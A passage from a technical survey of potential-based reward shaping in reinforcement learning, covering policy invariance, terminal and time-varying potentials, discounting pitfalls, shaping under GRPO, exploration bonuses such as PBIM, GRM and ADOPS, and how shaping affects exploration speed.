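| B → G | −1 | −1 + 0 + 1 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 9 = 8 |
| Total through A | −6 | −1 | −1 |
| Total through B | −5 | 0 | 0 |

At S, the original values of the two actions are −6 and −5. Subtracting Φ(S) = −5 gives −1 and 0, which match the sums of the shaped rewards. The route through B is optimal in every column.

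A consistent heuristic has no negative reduced costs, so every shaped reward is zero or negative, as in the column with Φ(B) = −1. An admissible heuristic gives Φ ≥ V*, so the shaped optimal value V* − Φ is zero or negative at every state, although individual shaped rewards may be positive. With Φ(B) = −9, the heuristic is neither consistent nor admissible, because the shaped reward for the last step and the shaped optimal value of B are both 8.

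Neither proof of sufficiency uses either property. Shaping preserves the optimal policy as long as the signal has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the potential Φ is bounded, and the designer handles the end of an episode correctly and uses the learner's own discount factor. Under these conditions, a heuristic that makes A* perform badly preserves the optimal policy just as a perfect heuristic does.

A* needs an admissible heuristic because it can stop before it has examined every route. An optimal policy is by definition the best of all policies, including those that take routes that look bad at first.

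Shaping preserves the optimal policy, but a learner can still make the mistake that A* made and fail to find that policy. Consider a learner that starts with an estimate of 0 for every action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. After each step, it replaces the estimate for that action with the reward it received plus the highest estimate at the next state. With Φ(B) = −9, suppose it tries the route through A first and then the route through B. Its estimate for going to B falls to −8, because the estimate doesn't yet include the 8 that follows. Its estimate for going to A settles at −1, so it never goes to B again. One more trip through B would have raised the estimate to −8 + 8 = 0 and corrected the mistake. With no progress signal, the same learner would have tried both routes twice and then settled on B.

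With discounting, the shaped reward no longer equals minus the reduced cost. It becomes −c(s,s') − γh(s') + h(s), which is larger by (1 − γ)h(s'). If γ is 0.9, the step from S to A has a shaped reward of −1 − 3.6 + 5 = 0.4, even though its reduced cost is 0. A consistent heuristic can therefore give positive shaped rewards.

With discounting, the perfect heuristic h* is also no longer the perfect potential. If every step costs 1 and the goal is 10 steps away, h* is 10, but with γ = 0.9 the discounted cost of those steps is only about 6.5. *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning* therefore proposes using the discounted value of the heuristic as the potential. This correction makes learning easier but doesn't change the optimal policies.

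### Why going round in circles doesn't pay

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) gives the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the dog to do the whole task may never have anything to reward, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. A human trainer can stop rewarding the earlier steps once the dog has learned them. If a program kept giving the first reward, a learner could collect it repeatedly by going in and out of the closet.

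Potential-based shaping prevents this because, without discounting, the changes in Φ around any closed loop add up to zero. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* identifies this property as the method's original motivation.

With discounting, a learner can earn something from the signal by looping. Bahrpeyma points out that individual steps in a loop may have positive shaping rewards, and that the cancellation guarantees only that no policy can raise its total return by looping. For example, if γ = 0.9, state X has a potential of −10 and state Y has a potential of 0, a learner that stays in X earns 0.9 · (−10) + 10 = 1 from the signal at every step. If it stays forever, its discounted total is 10. If it moves to Y immediately, it earns 0 + 10 = 10, and staying in Y earns nothing more. If it waits in X for a while and then moves, the total is again 10, so it gains nothing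 by waiting.

A newer theorem approaches the problem from the other direction, by asking which rewards for progress make every loop worth nothing. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, train models on tasks that involve a series of images. A program called a verifier checks which subgoals the model has completed and computes its progress as a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that a reward F(x,y) depends only on the progress x before a step and the progress y after it. Chen and colleagues call F loop-neutral if its rewards sum to zero over every sequence that ends at the level of progress where it began. They prove that F is loop-neutral exactly when

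F(x,y) = u(y) − u(x)

for some function u.

One direction of the proof follows from the usual cancellation, and the other uses only three loops. We write u(x) for F(0,x), the reward for going from no progress to x.

1. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0,0) = 0.
2. Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so F(x,0) = −u(x).
3. Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 is a loop, so u(x) + F(x,y) − u(y) = 0.

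The third equation shows that potential-based shaping keeps the optimal policy. With any shaping rule that isn't potential-based, the shaping rewards around some loop have a nonzero sum. If the sum is positive, the learner can gain reward by repeating the loop, and if it is negative, the rule penalises harmless detours.

This theorem covers a narrower class of signals than the 1999 theorem, since the reward may depend only on two progress scores and there is no discounting. It also concerns loops rather than optimal policies. A loop-neutral reward can still favour one ending over another, because its total is u at the end minus u at the start. This is intentional in *ViStep-RL*, since the change in progress is the main reward and a half-finished task earns partial credit.

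The theorem rules out the common practice of rewarding the current level of progress at every step. Chen and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. Suppose a task has ten subgoals of equal weight, the last of which is to give the answer, and an episode lasts ten steps. One run completes nine subgoals on the first step and then does nothing. Rewarding the level gives it 0.9 ten times, a total of 9. Another run completes one subgoal per step, finishes the task, and receives 0.1 + 0.2 + … + 1 = 5.5. Rewarding the change in progress instead gives 0.9 to the first run and 1 to the second. In longer episodes, the unfinished run's lead under the level reward grows in proportion to the number of steps.

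Rewarding changes also limits the effect of errors in the progress estimate. If each estimate is wrong by at most ε, the errors can shift a run's total reward by at most 2ε, because all but the first and last cancel. When levels are rewarded instead, the errors can shift the total by up to ε times the number of steps. However, Chen and colleagues point out that an error in the middle still distorts the rewards for the steps on either side of it, and their training method uses those individual rewards.

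### A numerical check with four potentials

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a large language model's ratings as the potential. From a description of the current state, the model rates from 0 to 1 how close the learner is to completing a subgoal. They conclude from the 1999 theorem that these ratings can be arbitrarily wrong at any state without changing the optimal policies, and check this on a small task.

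The task has three states. Moving forward takes the learner from the first state to the second, then to the third, where the episode ends with a reward of 1. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the learner to the first state. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to move forward twice, for a discounted return of 0.9. The task has only four deterministic policies, so Hounwanou and colleagues could compare all of them under each potential.

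| Potential | Optimal value at the first state | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.90 | forward, forward |
| 1 everywhere | 0.71 | forward, forward |
| Reversed sign | 1.40 | forward, forward |
| Adversarial, 10 to 20 times the task reward | −5.05 | forward, forward |

The adversarial potential changes the value of the best policy from 0.90 to −5.05, but moving forward twice is still the best policy.

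This checks the arithmetic on a fully known task, but it doesn't show that a learner would find the policy. Hounwanou and colleagues also trained agents on a larger task, finding a key and opening a door, but they switched shaping off because running the language model about twice per step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks.

In the second row of the table, the terminal state must have kept its potential of 1, because the reported shaped value of 0.71 equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. With a potential of 1 at the first state and 0 at the end, the shaped value would have been 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. None of the four potentials changed the best policy, but when the terminal state keeps its potential, a terminal potential of −3 would have made it better never to finish.

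The full method has a further problem, which doesn't show up in the three-state task because that task has no subgoals. The potential Φ(s,g) depends on the state s and the current subgoal g. At each step, the method adds γΦ(s',g) − Φ(s,g), using the old subgoal in both terms. If the learner completes g and moves on to a new subgoal g', the next step begins by subtracting Φ(s',g'), which doesn't cancel the Φ(s',g) that the learner has just received. When the model rates the finished subgoal at 1 and the new one at 0, the learner keeps the whole difference as a bonus for completing the subgoal. A policy that completes more subgoals can then collect more bonuses, whether or not it does better at the task. To restore the cancellation, the method would have to use γΦ(s',g') in place of γΦ(s',g), because the subgoal is part of the state on which the potential depends.

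## Conditions the guarantee needs: episode ends, discounts and the form of the signal

Potential-based shaping is safe because a learner gains reward when it enters a state and loses that gain when it leaves. An implementation breaks the guarantee if it gives the gain without the matching loss, most simply by ending the episode before the learner leaves the state.

### When the episode ends

Over N steps, the signal adds γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The proof for endless tasks relies on the first term shrinking to zero as N grows. If the episode stops at step N, that term remains, and the learner can influence it through the actions that lead to s_N.

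*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. From a state with a potential of 0, one action leads to goal g₁, with a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Another leads to goal g₂, with a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The episode ends at either goal. With a discount factor of γ, the shaped rewards are 1000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂, so the learner prefers g₁, the goal with no task reward, when γ > 10/99, or about 0.1. Learners nearly always use a higher discount factor than that.

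This would not happen if the learner had to stay at the goal forever and kept receiving the signal. At g₁ it would receive 1000γ − 1000 at every further step, and the discounted total of these losses, −1000γ, would cancel the gain from arriving. Training programs instead end the episode at the goal, so the learner keeps the gain.

Grześ's remedy is to set the terminal potential to zero. The signal then adds −Φ(s₀) to every episode's total, wherever the episode ends, and the two goals are worth 0 and 100 again. He had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this leaves γ^(N−1) Φ(s_{N−1}) in the total, so the same problem arises with the potential of the state before the goal.

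With γ = 1, setting the terminal potential to zero makes the total shaping reward depend only on the starting state, although the reward on the last step can look wrong. If Φ measures progress from 0 to 1, a finished task would naturally score 1. With a terminal potential of zero, a learner that succeeds from a state with a score of 0.9 instead receives −0.9 in shaping on its last step, which cancels what it collected on the way. The convention Φ = −h avoids this at the goal, where h is already 0, but not when an episode ends in failure. Suppose a robot falls over at an estimated distance of 50 from the goal, and the fall ends the episode. Its last step earns a shaping reward of +50, but this does not favour falling, because a robot that starts at an estimated distance of 60 receives a total of +60 from the signal whether it falls or succeeds.

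Grześ shows that when γ = 1 and every episode ends, any constant is a safe terminal potential, not just zero, provided all terminal states share it. With discounting, a shared constant C leaves a term γ^N C in the total, where N is the length of the episode. A positive C therefore encourages the learner to finish early, and a negative C encourages it to delay. The term shrinks as episodes get longer. With γ = 0.99, it is 37% of C after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

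A time limit creates many terminal states, because the episode can end wherever the learner is. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to deliver a parcel. Delivery earns 1 and ends the episode at a place with a potential of 0, while a shelf on the way has a potential of 5. With γ = 1 and no correction, standing by the shelf when time runs out beats delivering the parcel by 5 to 1. Under Grześ's rule, the shelf has a potential of 0 if the episode ends there and 5 if the robot is only passing.

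That rule assumes that the learner counts no reward after the cut. Some training programs instead treat a time limit as an interruption and add an estimate of the return that would have followed. For an optimal learner, the correct estimate in the shaped task is V*(s_N) − Φ(s_N), which already includes the missing loss. Setting Φ(s_N) to zero as well would count that loss twice. The designer therefore needs to know how the program handles the cut before choosing the potential there.

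Leftover potential can also distort games between several learners. In one of Grześ's examples, the first of two players chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the players receive 10 if their next actions match and −10 if they don't. A mismatch is not a Nash equilibrium (an outcome that no player can improve on by changing strategy alone), because the first player could do better by taking the safe branch. But a mismatch becomes an equilibrium if the game ends there and that state has a large enough potential.

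### When the discount factors differ

It is tempting to leave out γ and pay the plain change in score, Φ(s') − Φ(s). This is correct for a learner that doesn't discount. For one that does, the plain change splits into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping. The remainder is a reward for the level of the score, given at every step, so a learner can collect it by staying in high-scoring states.

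A learner with γ = 0.9 starts in a state with potential 0. It can finish at once for a task reward of 5, or move to a state X with potential 10 and stay there forever with no task reward. The plain change in potential gives 10 for the move to X and nothing afterwards, so moving to X is worth 10 and finishing is worth 5. The correct signal gives 9 for the move and then 9 − 10 = −1 for every step in X. These penalties total −9 after discounting, so moving to X is worth 0 and the learner should finish.

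When Φ is −h, the extra reward is −(1 − γ)h(s'), a small penalty for each step that leaves the learner short of the goal. The learner can reduce this penalty by reaching the goal sooner, but also by ending the episode in failure.

Because 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), the extra rewards have a discounted total of at most 1 when the potential is between 0 and 1. They therefore cannot reverse the preference between two policies whose discounted task returns differ by more than 1. But if the only task reward is 1 for success, no two policies differ by that much, so the limit offers no protection.

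The opposite mismatch has no such limit. If the shaping code uses 0.99 and the learner doesn't discount, the signal subtracts an extra 0.01·Φ(s') at every step. Spending 1,000 steps in states with a score of 1 then lowers the total reward by 10. Grześ's analysis explains why no coefficient other than the learner's discount works in general. A signal such as the plain change in score would need tuning to each task's transition probabilities to keep the optimal policy.

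### When the whole episode gets one score

With γ = 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the shaping rewards in an episode add up to −Φ(s₀). A learner that uses a separate reward for each step can still benefit from them, but many language models are trained on a single score for each response.

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a model writes several responses to the same prompt. If response i has a total reward of r_i, its advantage is

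A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Every response in the group starts from the same prompt, so potential-based shaping adds the same −Φ(s₀) to each total. Suppose Φ(s₀) is 0.3 and only the first of four responses is correct. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. The mean falls by 0.3 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change and the model receives the same update as it would without the signal. If all four responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if one was nearly right.

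Under this kind of training, a safe progress signal can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps. A signal that changes the advantages within a group is not potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, state a theorem that conflicts with this. They trained a reward model to judge the quality of a language model's written reasoning, for example whether it is coherent and free of repetition. They then used its score in GRPO, with the reward

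r = r_v · (1 − α + α·q).

Here r_v is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, q is the quality score mapped to between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. According to the theorem, this reward has the same set of optimal policies as r_v alone.

Two correct responses are enough to refute it. If their quality scores are 0.9 and 0.5, they earn 0.98 and 0.90 under the new reward. They were tied under r_v, so a policy that always wrote the second response was optimal there, but it is not optimal under the new reward.

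The error in Zhang and colleagues' proof concerns the end of the episode. They define the potential of a partly written response as its quality bonus if the final answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. The prompt has a potential of 0, so the shaping rewards add up to the finished response's bonus, which is how the bonus enters the reward. The proof then uses the familiar argument that shaping turns Q* into Q* − Φ, which requires a terminal potential of 0. No rewards follow the end of an episode, so the remaining value there is 0 with or without shaping, and 0 = 0 − Φ(s_N) only if Φ(s_N) is 0. But if the terminal potential were 0, the shaping rewards would also add up to 0 and the bonus would disappear.

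The potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct. A partly written response doesn't determine that, so the potential is not a function of the state.

A weaker guarantee does hold. Under the new reward, any correct response scores higher than any wrong one, so if the model can write a correct response to a prompt, the highest-scoring response is correct. The guarantee fails when chance affects correctness, such as when the model relies on a tool that sometimes breaks. An approach that succeeds 85% of the time with nearly perfect quality scores earns about 0.85, more than the roughly 0.8 earned by one that always succeeds with the lowest quality scores.

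GRPO also magnifies the preference for quality. If a group has two correct responses with rewards of 0.98 and 0.90, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for one correct and one wrong response. The small α therefore doesn't limit the bonus's effect when every response is correct.

The bonus may well be useful. Across three language models, it raised average scores on science and mathematics benchmarks by about 2 to 4 percentage points compared with training on r_v alone. But a safe signal would not have changed any update, so any real improvement must come from the non-invariant part of the reward.

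### Potentials that change during training

So far, Φ has been a fixed function of the state. Many progress estimates come from models that are still learning, so the same state may have a different score tomorrow. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the sufficiency theorem to potentials that change over time. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give their signal as

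F = γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s),

where the learner arrives in s at time t and in s' at time t + 1. The total is γ^N Φ_N(s_N) − Φ_0(s₀), so the terminal potential must still be zero.

The guarantee requires the program to subtract, when the learner leaves a state, the score it used when the learner arrived. Code that computes both scores with the latest version of the model breaks this rule. Suppose a state's score is 0.2 when the learner arrives and an update then raises it to 0.6. Ignoring the discount, the learner gains 0.2 on arrival and loses 0.6 on leaving, a net penalty of 0.4 for visiting a state that the model now rates more highly.

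The rule is easy to follow if the program computes each reward once, as the learner acts. But many learners also store past steps and train on them again later. Bahrpeyma notes that the learner's steps and the updates to the potential then run on separate schedules, whereas the theorem assumes a single schedule.

### Advice about actions

A score for each state cannot express advice such as "turn left here". In 2003 Eric Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan therefore let the potential depend on the action as well:

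F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a),

where a' is the learner's next action. The usual cancellation leaves

Q*_shaped(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,a).

When the potential Φ depends on the action as well as the state, shaping can subtract different amounts from the values of different actions, so their ranking can change. To recover the optimal policy, the learner must choose the action with the highest Q_shaped(s,a) + Φ(s,a).

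For example, suppose the true values of turning left and right are 5 and 4, and the advice assigns left a potential of 3 and right a potential of 0. Shaping subtracts these potentials, so the learned values are 2 and 4. A learner that compares the learned values turns right, which is the wrong action, even though the advice correctly favored left. Adding the potentials back before choosing corrects this by restoring the values to 5 and 4. This correction requires a learner that chooses by comparing action values, and some learners adjust a policy directly instead.

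People who give advice may find it easier to reward good moves than to design a potential. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for converting any such reward, R_expert, into a potential. They wanted a Φ for which the shaping signal matches the expert's reward:

γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = R_expert, or equivalently Φ(s,a) = −R_expert + γΦ(s',a').

The second form is the equation for the value of a policy whose reward is −R_expert, so a learner can estimate Φ with an ordinary value-learning algorithm while it learns the task. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the learner should add back Φ_0(s,a), the potential at the start of training, when it chooses actions. By their argument, a learner whose Φ starts at zero needs no correction.

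Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, showed that correcting with the initial potential is right only for the first action. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ_t(s,a), so the correction must use the current potential. The error is also visible in the method's goal. Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward equals the expert's reward on average, so an uncorrected learner maximises the task reward plus whatever the expert chose to reward.

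The test used a grid of four squares with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, even with more exploration. The corrected method found the route. But when the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The learner's action values reflect older, less negative potentials, while the correction adds the latest one, so the recommended actions look worse than they are.

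Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and chooses the action that maximises

Q_t(s,a) − ξ_t Φ_t(s,a).

The minus sign is there because Φ accumulates the negative of the expert's reward. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the learner ignores the advice, so it can reach an optimal policy if enough training remains.

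PIES found the best route on the small grid with either expert. With good advice, it also learned faster than an unadvised learner on a 20 × 20 grid and when balancing a pole on a cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose the fading speed separately for each kind of advice. On the small grid, they used C = 5 for the bad expert and C = 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed this way in advance.

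### Bonuses that depend on the learner's history

Learners in tasks with sparse rewards often receive a bonus for exploring, called intrinsic motivation, such as α/n on the nth visit to a state. These bonuses usually depend on what the learner has already done, so they are not differences between fixed state scores.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalise the potential to any quantity Φ_t that a program can compute from the history. Shaping is then safe if, at every time t, the expected value of

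γ^(N−t) Φ_N − Φ_t

doesn't depend on the action the learner takes at t. Setting Φ_N to zero and using a potential that ignores the current action is one way to meet this condition. Another is to let both terms depend on the action in ways that cancel.

Their first method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), uses this freedom. It pays each bonus F_t as usual until the last step of the episode, then takes everything back:

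F'_{N−1} = −(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

Dividing the later deduction by powers of γ makes it exactly cancel the earlier bonuses after discounting. The method requires episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on future actions. Most exploration bonuses meet the second requirement.

Generalised reward matching (GRM) allows earlier repayment. A schedule m_{t,i} specifies what share of the bonus from step i the learner repays at step t:

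F'_t = F_t − Σ_{i≤t} γ^(i−t) m_{t,i} F_i.

The subtracted shares of each bonus must add up to 1, and none may be subtracted before the learner receives the bonus. Forbes and colleagues tested a version that subtracts each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0 the bonuses cancel out immediately, and with a very large D the method becomes PBIM. They also prove that GRM can produce every potential-based signal that meets their condition.

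The comparison used a small grid in which the learner must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus for visiting a square was α/n, where n is the number of visits to that square so far, including the current one. With α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, waiting for one step reduces the final reward by at most 0.005, but a second visit to a square gives a bonus of 0.01, so the uncorrected bonus rewards stalling. The entries marked "centred" subtract the average bonus at each step so that the learner doesn't associate the end of an episode with a large loss.

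| Signal | Training steps to converge | Average episode length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | did not converge | 634.8 |
| Uncorrected bonus | 2.88 million | 60.5 |
| PBIM | did not converge | 635.9 |
| PBIM, centred | 1.67 million | 51.8 |
| GRM with D = 10, centred | 1.50 million | 37.1 |
| GRM with D = 1, centred | 2.62 million | 36.3 |

PBIM and GRM have the same optimal policies, but centred PBIM settled on routes about 15 steps longer than those found with GRM. Forbes and colleagues suggest that because PBIM subtracts the bonuses only at the end of the episode, long after the learner receives them, the learner is slow to discover that collecting them gains it nothing.

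The delay between a bonus and its repayment causes more trouble in long episodes. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are very rare. Episodes could last 4,500 steps and the bonuses had a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, so repaying an early bonus could multiply it by about 10¹⁹. In the earlier experiment, with at most 640 steps and γ = 0.995, the factor could not exceed 25. Agents trained with PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point, although each version had only one run.

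GRM worked best with the shortest delay, D = 1, but still scored lower than the uncorrected bonus. An adapted version of PIES reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Its performance was good at first, but declined as the bonus approached zero and did not recover, evidently because the learner still needed the bonus in this game.

Forbes and colleagues' 2025 alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would alter which actions look best. It keeps separate estimates for the task and the bonuses under the current policy. Let V_E and Q_E be the estimated values from the task reward, and V_I the estimated value of future bonuses. The gap between the state's combined value and the action's combined value is

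Ω = [V_E(s) + V_I(s)] − [Q_E(s,a) + F + γV_I(s')].

ADOPS adds a correction F₂ to the bonus F:

- if Q_E(s,a) < V_E(s), so that the action is worse than the current policy at the task, F₂ = min(0, Ω − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number;
- otherwise, F₂ = max(0, Ω).

Suppose the state is worth 10 from the task and 2 from bonuses, a total of 12. An action worth 9 from the task and 5 from bonuses has a total of 14, so it looks better than the current policy even though it is worse at the task. Ω is −2, and the correction brings the action's total to just below 12. If the action's bonuses had been worth 2, its total would have been 11, and ADOPS would not have changed them.

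The total of the corrected bonuses can depend on the learner's actions, unlike that of a potential-based signal. A copy of the task reward is a simple example of a safe signal with this property. It doubles every return, so the ranking of policies stays the same, but GRM would later subtract the whole bonus. This is consistent with the necessity half of the 1999 theorem, which concerns signals that must be safe for every task, whereas ADOPS adjusts its signal to the estimated values of the task at hand.

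ADOPS also works without episode ends and allows bonuses that depend on future actions, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the value estimates and applies only once training has converged. The guarantee also assumes that training doesn't settle on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two.

Value estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tried a variant that introduces the correction gradually. Across 20 runs of Montezuma's Revenge, both versions scored higher than PIES, GRM and PBIM. The gradual variant also scored statistically significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038).

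## How an estimate changes the speed of learning

Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy, so it affects only how a learner reaches that policy. For the simplest learners, it has exactly the same effect as starting with different value estimates.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for every action in every state. When action a takes the learner from s to s' with reward r, it updates one entry:

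Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)].

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of the error to correct.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping on top of the task reward. The other receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts at every step.

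This example reuses the graph with routes through A and B, with Φ(S) = −5 and the badly wrong Φ(B) = −9. Here γ is 1, α is ½ and Q₀ is 0 everywhere. Both learners go from S to B and receive a task reward of −4.

| | Shaped, starting at 0 | Unshaped, starting at Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for going to B | 0 | −5 |
| Reward | −4 − 9 + 5 = −8 | −4 |
| Best estimate at B | 0 | −9 |
| Error | −8 + 0 − 0 = −8 | −4 − 9 + 5 = −8 |
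| New estimate for going to B | −4 | −9 |

Both estimates fall by 4, and the same numbers, −9 and +5, appear in both errors. The shaped learner gets them from its reward, while the unshaped learner gets them from its starting values at B and S. Because Φ(s') is the same for every action at s', it can always be taken outside the maximum in this way. Wiewiora proves by induction that all later updates also match.

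The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s) in state s, whatever the action. A learner that chooses actions by comparing the estimates within a state behaves identically with either table. Nearly all the usual rules choose this way, including ε-greedy, which takes the action with the best estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise.

This explains why the greedy learner stopped trying the route through B after one attempt. Its shaping was equivalent to an initial estimate that B was 9 from the goal, when it was 1. The equivalence also fits the rule that terminal potentials must be zero, because the learner's estimate for a terminal state is 0 from the start. Wiewiora advises anyone using a table to set the starting values to Φ and leave the rewards unchanged.

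The equivalence need not hold for a neural network. In a table, the estimate for an action in a given state changes only when the learner takes that action there. A network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so an update in one state also changes the estimates for others. If a network's estimates started at Φ, they could drift away from it before the learner reached the states where they mattered. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) makes this point about a pole-balancing task, where untrained networks usually gave estimates between −1 and 1, but the estimates for unvisited states could drift at any time during training.

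The program can restore the match by computing each estimate as a fixed Φ(s) plus the network's output. The network then only has to learn the correction, or residual, and its errors are the same as those of a network trained on shaped rewards.

### From exponential to polynomial exploration

Starting values can greatly affect how long a learner takes to first find the goal. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) describes a chain of n states with the goal at the end. From each state after the first, one action leads a step forward and the other leads back to the start. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, everything else earns 0, and all estimates start at 0. The estimates then stay at 0 until the learner reaches the goal, so it chooses actions at random and takes 3·2^(n−2) − 2 steps on average to get there. With 20 states, that is 786,430 steps.

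Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that either of two small changes removes the exponential growth. The designer can give the learner a reward of −1 for every step, or keep the original reward and start the estimates at 1. Either way, the estimate for an action tends to fall when the learner tries it without reaching the goal, which makes the learner more likely to try a different action. In deterministic tasks where the goal is always reachable and no state has duplicate actions, the number of steps then grows no faster than n³.

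On a chain of six states, random wandering takes 46 steps on average. A learner that receives a penalty of 1 per step needs 21 steps, even if it breaks every tie in favour of going back to the start.

Counting attempts alone does not give this improvement. Koenig shows that a learner that always picks the action it has tried least often can still need 3·2^(n−2) − 2 steps on the chain. Q-learning does better because each estimate includes the best estimate at the next state, so the penalty for returning to well-explored states spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

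The two remedies are almost the same by Wiewiora's equivalence. Starting the estimates at 1 is like shaping with a potential of 1 everywhere except at the goal. Each ordinary step then has a reward of γ − 1, a small penalty, and the last step has a reward of 1 − 1 = 0. This potential contains no information about where the goal is, yet it changes exploration from exponential to polynomial.

These results count the steps until the learner first reaches the goal, not until it has learned the best route. They also assume that actions have predictable effects. Koenig points out that when chance is involved, a run of bad luck can push an action's estimate below its true value, and a greedy learner may never try that action again.

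Without information about the task, no algorithm can improve on n³ in general. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons give a family of tasks on which any algorithm that starts without such information can need (n³ − n)/6 steps. An algorithm that builds a map as it explores is faster on some tasks, but not on the tasks in this family.

### A limit for learners that already explore well

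The chain is very hard for a learner that explores at random. Shaping can help a learner less if it explores systematically, and *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* quantifies how much less.

The analysis concerns algorithms such as UCRL2, which acts as though the world were as favourable as its data allow. In these tasks the learner maximises its average reward per step, and its regret is the total reward it loses compared with an optimal policy. The bound on UCRL2's regret is proportional to the maximum expected hitting cost, κ, as long as κ is at least 1. κ is defined using the shortfall at each step, which is the largest possible reward minus the reward received. For each pair of states, there is a smallest expected total shortfall that any policy can achieve in going from the first to the second. κ is the largest of these totals over all pairs.

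The paper's example has two states. Each step earns 0.89 in the first and 0.90 in the second, the largest possible reward is 1, and an attempt to switch states succeeds 5% of the time. A switch takes 20 attempts on average, so the expected cost is 20 × 0.11 = 2.2 from the first state to the second and 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 in the other direction. κ is the larger of these, 2.2. Giving the second state a potential of 0.1 makes both costs 2.1, which is the lowest κ that shaping can achieve here. If the second state had earned almost 1 per step, the costs would have been 2.2 and nearly 0, and balancing them would have nearly halved κ.

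That is also the limit in general. For any potential,

κ/2 ≤ κ_shaped ≤ 2κ,

provided that κ is finite and the best average reward is below the largest possible reward. To see why, take the pair of states with the largest cost. Shaping adds some amount to the cost in one direction and subtracts the same amount in the other, so the two costs have the same sum as before. That sum was at least κ, since neither cost was negative, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. The upper limit follows because shaping with −Φ undoes shaping with Φ.

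A perfect potential therefore at most halves this regret bound, and a terrible one at most doubles it. The bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows with κ², so it changes by a factor of about four at most. However, the theorem requires the shaped rewards to stay between 0 and the original maximum, and a designer who doesn't know the task can't be sure that they will. It also limits the change in the bound, not in the regret itself. The paper notes that simpler or discounted learners may gain more, as the learner on the chain does.

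### Using an estimate to rule out states

A designer who trusts an estimate can get more out of it by using it to guide exploration than by using it as a potential. Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and adds a bonus for trying actions it has rarely taken. They assume the designer has an estimate Ṽ and a factor β, at least 1, with V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. Their version makes the bonuses proportional to the estimate and caps the computed value of each state at βṼ(s).

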